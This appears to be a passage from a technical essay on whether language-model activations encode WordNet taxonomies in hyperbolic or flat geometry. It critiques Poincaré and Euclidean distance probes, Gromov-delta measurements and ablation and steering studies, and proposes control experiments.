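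Voita and Titov designed their method for classification, so a distance probe must first assign a probability to each path length. One option is to assume that the probe's errors follow a Laplace distribution, which matches the absolute-error loss. A probe with an average error of m links then needs about log₂(2em) bits per pair, or 3.0 bits when m = 1.5 and 4.0 when m = 3. Each block of data should introduce new words, not just new pairs of familiar ones. If the Poincaré probe only memorises, it will have little advantage on each new block. If it recovers a general layout, it should save bits from early on, whether that layout is flat or hyperbolic.

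### Nonlinear probes without negative curvature

The Poincaré probe is both nonlinear and hyperbolic, so comparing it with other nonlinear probes can show which property matters. The probes below suit this comparison because they have almost the same number of parameters as the Poincaré probe.

**A radial Euclidean probe** maps each word's activation h to x = Ah + b, rescales x to length ‖x‖ᵖ, and measures the Euclidean distance between the results. The power p is trained and starts at 1, where the probe is linear. Like the exponential map, the rescaling changes only a vector's length, not its direction, and p adds one parameter, as curvature does. The most similar published probes, in *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More* (2024), apply a nonlinear function to each mapped word before measuring distance. One of these functions depends only on the vector's length, but it replaces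 the vector with a single number and so discards the direction.

**A spherical probe** has positive curvature. With curvature κ, its law of cosines is

cos(√κ d) = cos(√κ rᵢ) cos(√κ rⱼ) + sin(√κ rᵢ) sin(√κ rⱼ) cos θ

The spherical probe also becomes Euclidean as its curvature approaches zero, so it has the same built-in advantage over the Euclidean probe as the Poincaré probe. Points on the sphere can be at most π/√κ apart, so κ must stay below about 0.33 for squared distances to match a longest path of 30 links. If the activations are hyperbolic, training should push κ towards zero and the spherical probe should gain little over the Euclidean one. If the spherical and Poincaré probes improve by similar amounts, that would suggest that the flexibility of an adjustable curvature matters more than the geometry.

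**A kernel probe**, the approach of White and colleagues, replaces the usual product of two mapped vectors with a similarity function, or kernel. The squared distance is then each word's similarity to itself, added together, minus twice their similarity to each other. White and colleagues tested three nonlinear kernels on parse trees with multilingual BERT. The best was the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which gives

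d² = 2 − 2 exp(−‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²/2σ²)

It recovered more parse edges than the linear probe in all six languages, rising from 58.0% to 62.8% in English and from 48.5% to 57.0% in Tamil. However, it had the best distance correlation in only two languages, and in English the correlation fell from 0.738 to 0.721.

White and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes at least part of its syntax nonlinearly, but the RBF result does not show this. In the formula, d² always rises with ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖, so a linear probe with the same B would rank all pairs in the same order, recover the same parse edges and have the same rank correlation. The improvement must therefore come from a better B, due to either the kernel's effect on training or the regularisation they added. As they note, the kernel's gradient shrinks for distant words, so training concentrates on close ones.

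The RBF kernel is still a useful control because hyperbolic distance also changes which errors dominate training. For WordNet, the kernel probe needs a trained output multiplier because the kernel's squared distance, d², can never exceed 2.

Unlike the RBF kernel, a polynomial kernel can change the order of the pairs by distance. With degree 2 and k = 4, it turns each word's 4 coordinates into 14: the original 4, their 4 squares and their 6 pairwise products. The words then lie on a curved surface in a flat 14-dimensional space. Using this kernel tests whether a small probe benefits from extra room even without negative curvature. In White and colleagues' experiment, the polynomial kernel raised the correlation in English and Tamil but lowered it in the other four languages.

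If one of these flat probes matches the Poincaré probe on held-out words across the range of k, the gain does not require negative curvature. If they all do worse, the case for hyperbolic geometry is stronger, though some other flat probe might still match the Poincaré probe.

### Moving the origin

The Poincaré probe can use a word's distance from the origin, which the Euclidean distance probe ignores. A researcher can test how much the Poincaré probe's lead depends on this by adding a fixed vector to every activation and retraining both probes without an offset. The Euclidean probe's result should change only through random variation.

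If the Poincaré probe is only memorising and has enough free directions, its training score should also stay nearly the same when the origin is shifted, because retraining can compensate. If it uses a real layout with a natural centre, its held-out score should be highest when the origin is near the root of the taxonomy. The flat layout with one axis per link is also centred on the root, so a peak there would be evidence of a real layout, but not necessarily a hyperbolic one.

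### Should a probe be weak?

Hewitt and Liang favour probes that cannot memorise much. They found that dropout, the usual way of restraining a classifier, did not reliably improve selectivity, but reducing the number of hidden units did. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered accuracy only from 97.3% to 97.2%. A small k similarly limits how much a distance probe can memorise, although at the same k a hyperbolic probe can memorise more than a Euclidean one.

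*A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* accepts that probes should be simpler than task models, but argues that there is no other reason to design them differently. Training Hewitt and Manning's distance function with a standard parsing loss raised the share of edges recovered in English by 11.1 points without changing the number of parameters. The original probe scored higher on distance correlation in all nine languages, but recomputing the distances from the predicted trees reduced the average gap to 0.0006. The paper concludes that researchers must justify their choice of evaluation metric. Matching the number of parameters is therefore not enough for a fair comparison of geometries, because the loss and the evaluation metric can also favour one of them.

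Pimentel and colleagues reject the preference for weak probes. They treat probing as estimating the mutual information between a representation and a property, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Any probe gives a lower bound on this information, up to sampling error, and the most accurate probe gives the tightest bound. On this view, there is no difference between a probe learning the task and a representation encoding it.

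The main reply is that information alone does not capture how easy a property is to use. Pimentel and colleagues themselves prove that BERT's activations contain no more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence does, and they call for a formal definition of ease of extraction. Voita and Titov's description length is one attempt to measure that ease. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) also selects probes by their information estimates, but it acknowledges a mismatch between that criterion and its real aim of learning how a representation is structured.

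The exponential map that takes a word's vector into the hyperbolic ball is invertible, so it preserves all the information in the vector. Mutual information therefore cannot favour either flat or hyperbolic space. Pimentel and colleagues' argument is a good reason to use the strongest available probe when testing whether the activations contain the taxonomy at all. We need probes of matched capacity and the controls above to test how the activations arrange it.

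### Do baselines without syntax settle the matter?

Chen and colleagues mainly defend their Poincaré probe on the grounds that it had no advantage on inputs without syntax. They judge a probe by its sensitivity, meaning it should score high when the structure is present and low when it is absent. *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?* (2023) later adopted much the same criterion, and recent reviews such as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still recommend control tasks for a similar purpose.

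The defence works against the claim that the Poincaré probe is simply a stronger parser, though the evidence is slightly less clean than the main results suggest. When Chen and colleagues trained distance and depth together, the Poincaré probe recovered 45.1% of edges from the word-order baseline, compared with 43.4% for the Euclidean probe. But this 1.7-point lead is smaller than its 4.4-point lead on BERT-base in the same set-up.

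The Poincaré probe's lack of a lead on ELMo0 and the word-order baseline is not evidence against the possibility that BERT stores parse trees in a flat layout and the probe reads them out more compactly. Extra room for branches helps only if the input contains branches. ELMo0 has no information about the rest of the sentence, and the word-order baseline contains only a chain, so the probe should have no lead on these inputs whether BERT's layout is flat or hyperbolic. The GRU results support the read-out explanation, since a hyperbolic output did help on ELMo0 once the GRU had built a tree.

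A better baseline would contain a tree in a layout known to be flat. A researcher could create one artificially for WordNet:

1. Build a random branch embedding of the pruned taxonomy, in which every link has its own random direction, with as many dimensions as the activations.
2. Add noise until a full-rank Euclidean probe scores the same on held-out words as it does on the real activations.
3. Train both probes on these vectors at every k.

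This layout is flat, so if the Poincaré probe outperforms the Euclidean probe by the same margin on these vectors as on the language model's activations, that margin is not evidence that the activations are hyperbolic. The calculations for nodes with many children suggest that the Poincaré probe would have some advantage on these vectors at small k. A clearly larger advantage on the real activations would be much harder to attribute to the probe.

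### Better taxonomy scores in almost flat space

A hyperbolic model can do better on a taxonomy without making much use of its curvature, as *Is the Geometry Doing the Work?* (Kim, Kim and Jang, 2026) shows in an audit of seven released versions of MERU, HyCoCLIP and PHyCLIP. These image models resemble CLIP but learn to place images and captions in hyperbolic space, with general concepts meant to lie near the origin and specific ones further out.

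Kim and colleagues compared the angles between vectors with WordNet distance for the 100 class names in the image dataset CIFAR-100. The correlation was 0.370 for the ordinary CLIP model, 0.489 for MERU, 0.465 for HyCoCLIP and 0.456 for PHyCLIP at the same model size. The highest average, 0.508, came from retrained versions of HyCoCLIP whose curvature had shrunk almost to zero, at about −0.009.

For MERU, angle alone explained 23.9% of the variance in WordNet distance. Adding the difference in vector length explained at most another 0.3 percentage points in any of the hyperbolic models. The improvement over CLIP was therefore in the angles, which a flat space can represent equally well.

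This test could have missed a small effect. In checks with artificial signals, it reliably detected an R² increase of 0.02 but had only an 80% chance of detecting one of about 0.009. The 100 classes are also all specific concepts, so their lengths might be similar even if length did encode generality. A second test compared classes with their more general categories and found no more ordering by length in the released models than among randomly re-paired classes. That test was less sensitive, and an effect had to reach about 13.5 percentage points to have an 80% chance of being detected.

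The clearest result is that curvature had little effect on the distances. Kim and colleagues measure this effect with u = sinh(√c r), for a point at hyperbolic radius r in a space of curvature −c. At u = 0.84, curvature stretches distances locally by 10%. The largest u they observed on images was 0.37, where the stretch is about 2%.

For a Poincaré probe with curvature −1 and a squared-distance target, a word four links below a root at the centre should have radius 2, which gives u = 3.6. Curvature has a large effect on such a probe, so the audit does not imply that its gains also come from something other than curvature. But if a probe showed gains with u well below 0.84, curvature would be an unlikely cause.

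Klubička and Kelleher (2023), in *Probing Taxonomic and Thematic Embeddings for Taxonomic Information*, tested vector length on a task where it should matter more. They gave a classifier the vectors for a word and its direct hypernym and asked which was the hypernym. To isolate length, they replaced each vector's coordinates with random values and rescaled the result to the original length. The scores below are areas under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

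| Embedding | Full vectors | Length removed | Length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec, ordinary text | 0.916 | 0.906 | 0.504 |
| GloVe, ordinary text | 0.933 | 0.911 | 0.500 |
| word2vec, WordNet walks | 0.926 | 0.907 | 0.529 |
| GloVe, WordNet walks | 0.882 | 0.844 | 0.662 |

The last two rows are embeddings trained on word sequences from random walks through WordNet. Vector length was clearly informative only for these, and mainly for GloVe. Klubička and Kelleher report that hypernyms have the longer vectors in both, although the median lengths in their text seem to show the reverse. The reported order is the opposite of the usual Poincaré arrangement.

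The high scores for full vectors should be interpreted cautiously because, although the test pairs were new, their words could appear in training. A classifier that saw only one of the two words still scored about 0.85. This means much of the performance came from recognising words that are usually hypernyms or usually not.

Both studies find that a vector's length adds little information beyond its direction, at least in vectors not trained on WordNet. However, they measured the length of the whole vector, while a Poincaré probe uses its length after a linear map. Depth probes on BERT accurately recover a word's depth from the length of its mapped activation. A language model could therefore encode generality as length within a few directions, even if the length of the whole activation is uninformative.

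## Evidence from the activations themselves

The phrase "the model's geometry" can refer to the distances among raw activations, to the distances within some subspace of them, or to the structure that later layers use to compute an answer. These can differ, so each needs its own evidence. For example, a model could encode a clean taxonomy in 200 of its 4,096 directions while spelling, grammar and topic dominate the raw distances. It could also encode a taxonomy that no later layer uses.

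### Gromov δ for a tree and a square

Gromov δ measures, without a probe, how far a set of distances departs from those of a tree. Four points can be split into two pairs in three ways, and each split gives a sum of the two distances within the pairs. δ is half the difference between the two largest sums, and it is 0 for any four nodes of a tree.

For the four corners of a square with sides of length 1, each pair of opposite sides adds up to 2 and the diagonals add up to 2√2, or about 2.83, so δ is half the difference, about 0.41.

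Doubling the size of the square doubles δ, so researchers usually divide δ by the diameter, the largest distance between any two points in the set. The square has a diameter of 1.41, which gives a ratio of 0.29, and this ratio stays the same if the square is scaled.

The ratio can be near 0 even without a hierarchy. If all the points are equally far apart, like the leaves of a star (a tree with one centre and a leaf for each point), the three sums are equal and δ is 0. Random vectors with 4,096 coordinates are almost equally far apart, and their ratio averages less than 0.01.

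A flat layout of a taxonomy can also have a low ratio of δ to diameter. In the layout with one axis per link, four nodes in a row have a δ of 0.048 and a diameter of √3, for a ratio of 0.03. A low ratio therefore can't distinguish a hyperbolic layout from a flat one, and it is hard to interpret without a baseline of random vectors.

### The hyperbolicity atlas and its scale

In their atlas of hidden states, Yang and colleagues report this ratio for ten open models from the Llama, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 families. For each prompt and layer, they took the activations of all the prompt's tokens, sampled 2,000 sets of four and divided the estimated δ by the diameter. The medians for Qwen2.5-7B show the typical pattern:

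| Prompts | Token embeddings | Middle layers | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 0.860 | 0.996 | 0.549 |
| HumanEval (code) | 0.905 | 0.995 | 0.676 |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 0.895 | 0.995 | 0.648 |
| TruthfulQA (factual questions) | 0.310 | 0.996 | 0.604 |

Values fell from the middle layers to the final ones for every model and every set of prompts. Lower values mean more tree-like distances, so the atlas describes the final layers as more tree-like. Training on code also seemed to lower the values. On the code prompts, the coding version of Qwen2.5-7B had a final-layer median of 0.438, compared with 0.676 for the base model.

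However, the ratio as the paper defines it can't be 0.995. Take four points a, b, c and d, and suppose that ad + bc is the largest of the three sums ab + cd, ac + bd and ad + bc. By the triangle inequality, ad is at most ab + bd and at most ac + cd, while bc is at most ab + ac and at most bd + cd. Adding these four inequalities shows that the largest sum is at most the other two combined. The second-largest sum is therefore at least half the largest, so the gap between them is at most half the largest sum. The largest sum contains two distances and is at most twice the diameter, so the gap is at most the diameter and δ is at most half the diameter.

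The atlas uses Euclidean distances, for which Ptolemy's inequality, relating the six distances among four points in flat space, lowers the limit further, from 0.5 to 0.293, the value for the four corners of a square. Every median in the paper's tables is above 0.293. Some researchers report 2δ divided by the diameter, which would raise the limit to 0.586, but all the middle-layer medians and several of the final-layer ones are above that too.

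The paper treats 1 as the upper end of the scale and doesn't explain why. The calculation may subtract the smallest sum instead of the second largest, which would allow values up to 1. Two tight clusters far apart would then score close to 1, although their distances are almost exactly those of a tree. This is only a guess, but if it is right, the middle layers might be the more tree-like ones. The atlas is weak evidence about either set of layers until someone reproduces it with a correct scale.

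Even a corrected atlas would not measure taxonomy, because its points are the tokens of one prompt, and the distances between them reflect grammar, position and topic as well as meaning. Its pattern across layers also differs from the probing results of Orhan and colleagues, who found WordNet distances easiest to recover in the middle layers and harder near the end. A more relevant measurement would average each WordNet noun's activations over several sentences and report the correlation between raw distance and path length alongside δ.

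### Token embeddings and word frequency

Other measurements concern token embeddings, the vectors that a model looks up for its input tokens before the first layer. Yang, B and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperbolic Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, describe these embeddings as having hyperbolic characteristics that indicate a latent tree-like structure. *HELM* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from Ricci curvature, a local measure of how a space bends. It reports negative curvature for the vast majority of tokens, with widely varying values. Both papers use the measurements to motivate language models or fine-tuning methods that work in hyperbolic space.

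*Enhancing LLM Complex Reasoning Capability Through Hyperbolic Geometry* reports significant hyperbolicity in hidden states as well as token embeddings. This is hard to reconcile with the atlas's description of the middle layers as far from tree-like, and the problem with the atlas's scale makes it difficult to say which is right.

In the fine-tuning paper, frequent tokens such as "the" also lie near the origin and rare ones lie further out. Frequent nouns, such as "thing", "person" and "animal", also tend to be general. A Poincaré probe that placed frequent words near the centre and rare ones near the edge would therefore position many general concepts roughly correctly for a taxonomy, without using any information about which things are kinds of others.

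Frequency can be separated from generality because some words are more common than the broader terms above them in WordNet. "Dog", for example, is much more common than "canine", "carnivore" or "placental". A researcher could collect such pairs and check which word the probe places nearer the root. If it is usually the more frequent word, the radius mostly encodes frequency.

### Directions from parent to child

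The best-known claim about a taxonomy subspace comes from Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. They start from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model encodes a concept as a direction. Moving an internal vector from "bird" towards "fish" should change which kind of animal the model represents, but should leave the probability that it is an animal unchanged. From this requirement they derive that the step from a parent concept to its child is perpendicular to the parent's vector:

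(child − parent) · parent = 0

The vector for mammal is the vector for animal plus a perpendicular refinement, so the two vectors are not perpendicular to each other. Park and colleagues tested the prediction on 957 WordNet concepts in Google's Gemma, and the final version of the paper adds results for LLaMA-3. They analyzed the models' output word vectors rather than activations. The models use these vectors to score each possible next token.

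If all the steps have the same length and are perpendicular to one another, they form the layout with one axis per link, and squared Euclidean distance equals path length. The test by Park and colleagues checks only part of this, because it doesn't involve the angle between siblings. Suppose bird and fish each add a step of length 1 to animal, and both steps are perpendicular to animal. They pass the test whatever the angle between the two steps, but the squared distance between bird and fish depends on that angle. It is 2, which matches the path length, if the steps are perpendicular to each other, 3 if they are 120° apart, and 4 if they point in opposite directions.

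A Euclidean probe can correct some of these departures because its matrix can stretch short steps and turn skewed angles into right angles. The correction can be exact only if no step is a weighted sum of the others. Two steps in opposite directions violate this condition, and no linear map can make them perpendicular.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, challenges the interpretation of this orthogonality. One reason for doubt is that each concept's vector comes from the words below it, and a parent's words include its child's. Suppose that every word had a random vector of length 1, perpendicular to all the others and unrelated to its meaning. Let the parent's vector be the average of 100 words and the child's the average of 20 of the same words. Then

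- parent · parent = 100 × (1/100)² = 0.01
- child · parent = 20 × (1/20) × (1/100) = 0.01

The difference is 0, so the step from parent to child is exactly perpendicular to the parent, even though the vectors contain no information about the taxonomy. For a wrong parent that shares no words with the child, child · parent is 0 and the angle is about 114°. Comparing true parents with shuffled ones could therefore show a clear difference even for meaningless vectors. Park and colleagues don't use a plain average, so the calculation doesn't apply exactly, but it shows the need for a control that shuffles the vectors among the words before computing any concept vectors.

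The slides for the paper compare WordNet path lengths with cosine similarities in Gemma 2B, with shuffled vectors as a control. This comparison is closer to what a distance probe measures. But a probe uses the activation of the single word "animal", which may be quite different from a vector estimated from all the animal words.

### Geometry from word co-occurrence

Nava and Wyart explain a similar geometry without assuming that the model needs it for anything. After correcting for word frequency, they found that the tendency of two words to appear near each other falls roughly exponentially with their path length d. In an idealised version of word2vec, the inner product of two word vectors follows the same curve:

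vᵢ · vⱼ = α exp(−βd)

For their example taxonomy of organisms, they fitted α = 1.967 and β = 1.235. Every word then has the same squared length, α, so length says nothing about generality, unlike in the Poincaré arrangement. The squared distance between two words is 2α(1 − exp(−βd)), which rises with path length but soon levels off:

| Path length | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance, as a share of its limit | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

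Without noise, the raw distances would still have a perfect rank correlation with path length. But the squared distances for words 4 links apart and words 8 links apart differ by less than 1%, and a small amount of noise would hide that difference.

A linear probe can recover the differences because they lie in separate directions. The organism taxonomy has the same shape as our toy one, so we can apply the fitted curve to the toy taxonomy. We then calculate how much the words vary along each main direction (the eigenvalues of the matrix of inner products). On a scale where the average is 1, the largest value is 1.76, for a direction in which all seven words have the same sign. The next is 1.38, for the split between animals and vehicles. The splits between dog and cat and between car and truck are 0.92 each, and the remaining values are 0.88, 0.61 and 0.54.

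All seven values are above zero, so no word's vector is a weighted sum of the others. A linear map can therefore send the seven vectors exactly to the layout with one axis per link, so a six-dimensional squared Euclidean probe would recover every path length in the toy taxonomy exactly. On this account, word statistics alone are enough for a Euclidean probe to succeed, even if the activations have no hyperbolic structure.

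To test the theory on real word vectors, Nava and Wyart sampled binary subtrees of 15 words from WordNet, up to 5,000 for each root word. They compared the main directions of the vectors with those the theory predicts. The match was well above a shuffled baseline for word2vec and for the output word vectors of Gemma 2B.

Their theoretical vectors also reproduced Park and colleagues' result that steps from parent to child are close to perpendicular to the parent. This holds for vectors estimated from many words, but with the theoretical vectors of the single words "animal" and "dog", the step from animal to dog makes an angle of about 127° with animal.

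The theory explains word2vec much better than it explains a language model. It doesn't cover how a transformer learns, and the tests leave out ambiguous words, which a language model interprets from context. The language model test covers only output vectors from one small model, so the geometry of the middle layers could differ. A shuffled baseline is also fairly easy to beat, because any vectors that separate animals from plants would do better. Even so, a researcher who finds a hierarchy in a model's activations should check whether embeddings built from co-occurrence alone give the same result.

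### Subspaces that differ between domains

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, studied the layers in between and included names that span several tokens. For each domain and each level of the hierarchy, they trained a linear map from the activation of a child, such as Osaka, to the representation of its parent, Japan. To test whether the maps generalise, they held out whole branches, for example by training on places in Europe, the Americas and Oceania and testing on places in Asia and Africa.

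They used each map to calculate a vector for every parent, such as "part of Japan". Accuracy is how often the best-matching vector belongs to the correct parent. For what they call causality, they subtracted the vector for the true parent from the child's activation, added the vector for another parent, and checked whether the model then preferred the new parent. These are the scores for Llama 3.1 8B:

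| Domain | Accuracy | Causality |
|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Research topics | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| People | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Organisations | 0.93 | 0.57 |
| Organisms | 0.72 | 0.57 |

The edit made the model call Hank Aaron a soccer player instead of a baseball player, but it did not make the model call LeBron James a tennis player. The scores apply only to facts the model had already identified correctly in a multiple-choice test, so they probably overstate how well the model represents the hierarchies as a whole.

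The maps worked best with about 150 to 250 dimensions, in models whose activations have roughly 3,000 to 5,000. This range doesn't directly determine the best dimension for a distance probe, because choosing among hundreds of parents is a different task from predicting path length. But it suggests that a probe with k = 8, whether Euclidean or hyperbolic, discards much of the information about a hierarchy in the activations.

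When Sakata and colleagues applied a map learned in one domain to another, accuracy often stayed fairly high, but causality dropped sharply, in some cases almost to zero. The directions that influence the model's answers therefore seem to differ between domains. If they also differ between WordNet's branches, a probe for the whole taxonomy would need enough dimensions to cover several subspaces at once, and researchers should also compare Euclidean and hyperbolic probes within single branches.

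Sakata and colleagues conclude that the hierarchies have a similar shape in every domain, even though they occupy different subspaces. They compared the shapes using persistent homology, which records the clusters and loops in a set of points at different scales. The average difference was 1.88 between two hierarchical domains and 4.87 between a hierarchical domain and ordinary text. Processing may account for part of this gap, because they passed the hierarchical points through the learned maps and scaled them to length 1, but used raw activations for the nouns from ordinary text.

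These results show that linear maps can recover parents from activations. The study didn't fit distances, so it leaves open whether distances within the subspaces are flat or hyperbolic.

### Removing the directions a probe finds

A direction that predicts the taxonomy may play no part in the model's answers. *H-Probes* tests this by ablation, which means removing the directions a probe uses and running the model again. If P is the projection onto those directions, the edited activation is

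x′ = x − Px

The main task was to find paths through binary trees of up to seven nodes. In a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, the researchers removed the five dimensions of the distance probe and the single direction of the depth probe at layer 31. Accuracy fell about as much as when they removed the six directions in which the model's reasoning text varies most. It fell somewhat more when they removed the six main directions of the tree-node activations.

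*H-Probes* also applied the method to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with another language model judging which reasoning steps depended on which. These are the drops in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Model | Distance probe's directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 14B reasoning model | 5.49 | 2.75 |
| 14B chat model | 33.77 | 6.23 |

The random directions are a weak control, so the second row is weaker evidence that the chat model uses the hierarchy than it looks. The probes could use only the ten directions of greatest variation, which hold about 90% of the variance in most layers. A random subspace of five or six dimensions, out of about 5,000, holds about 0.1%. Removing the probe's directions therefore changes the activations far more than removing random ones, whatever information they contain. The probe's correlation with distance was also only 0.26 for the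 chat model on these problems, which makes it less likely that the loss of hierarchy caused the 34-point drop.

A fairer control would remove random directions chosen from the same ten, matched for variance. The paper describes its results outside the tree task as exploratory and notes that the ablations don't rule out all confounding. All its probes are Euclidean, so even an unconfounded result would show only that the model uses the subspace, not that it uses a particular geometry.

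### Steering with a hyperbolic and a Euclidean probe

Zhang and colleagues compared the two geometries by changing a model's activations, though their probe predicts uncertainty about the next token instead of taxonomy distance. When the model was unsure of the next token, they moved its activation towards the region where the probe predicts low uncertainty, then let the model continue. They edited only about 1% to 3% of the tokens in a typical solution.

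They trained a Euclidean version of the probe in the same way and matched the median size of its edits to that of the hyperbolic version. It predicted uncertainty at least as well. These are the accuracies of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on two sets of mathematics problems, using the paper's main way of choosing a direction:

| | MATH-500 (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 74.20 | 84.84 |
| Hyperbolic probe | 76.00 | 85.37 |
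| Euclidean probe | 73.40 | 84.69 |

Across both sets, the hyperbolic version solved 48 problems that the Euclidean version missed, and missed 26 that the Euclidean version solved. A gap that large would be unlikely if the two were equally good (p is about 0.015). But Zhang and colleagues chose the hyperbolic step size using these same test problems, then set the Euclidean step to match without tuning it separately, so the comparison favours the hyperbolic version.

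A much simpler edit, which added one fixed vector at the same uncertain tokens with the same edit size, matched the hyperbolic probe's score of 76.00% on MATH-500. On GSM8K it gained only 0.08 points, compared with 0.53 for the hyperbolic probe. With another method, which moves activations towards the centre of the probe's space, the hyperbolic version led by 0.80 points on MATH-500 and tied on GSM8K.

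The study is a good example of how to test geometry because it compares the effects of edits instead of probe scores, but it doesn't show that the language model's activations are hyperbolic. Both probes contain a non-linear network with a hidden layer, and the hyperbolic probe's better edits could come from how curvature affected that network's training. A spherical probe or a different non-linear flat probe might improve the edits as much.

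### An equivalent test for taxonomy

There seems to be no published steering comparison of this kind for a taxonomy. One could proceed as follows:

1. Train a Euclidean and a Poincaré probe on WordNet path lengths, with the same k, layer and training words.
2. Choose held-out words that the model can classify, using prompts such as "A dog is a kind of".
3. Move the activation of "dog" part of the way towards that of "sparrow" in each probe's space, and calculate the smallest change to the activation that produces this move.
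4. Rescale the two changes to the same length and run the rest of the model with each.
5. Record how the probabilities of "mammal", "bird" and "animal" change.

It is important to move "dog" only part of the way to "sparrow". For either probe, the smallest change to the activation of "dog" that moves it all the way to the position of "sparrow" is the part of the difference between the two words' activations that lies in the probe's k directions. Because this formula is the same for both probes, curvature would matter only through the directions selected in training.

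If each taxonomy link has its own axis in Euclidean space, the point halfway between dog and truck is equally far from dog, animal, entity, vehicle and truck, so a halfway edit doesn't favour the shared ancestor. In hyperbolic space, by contrast, the shortest route between two words bends towards the centre. For two words at radius 5 and at a right angle to each other, an edit to the halfway point is only 8° from the direction of the centre, compared with 45° in Euclidean space.

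If later layers respond to hyperbolic distances, moving an activation halfway from "dog" to "sparrow" in the Poincaré probe's space should make the model less likely to answer "mammal" and more likely to name a category that includes both dogs and sparrows. A Euclidean edit of the same size should do this less reliably. A Euclidean edit straight toward the centre is an essential control, because weakening any specific information about dogs might also produce a more general answer. Other controls should include a fixed direction, random directions with matched variance, and a probe trained on the control taxonomy. The researcher should choose each probe's edit size using separate words, then report results over a range of sizes.
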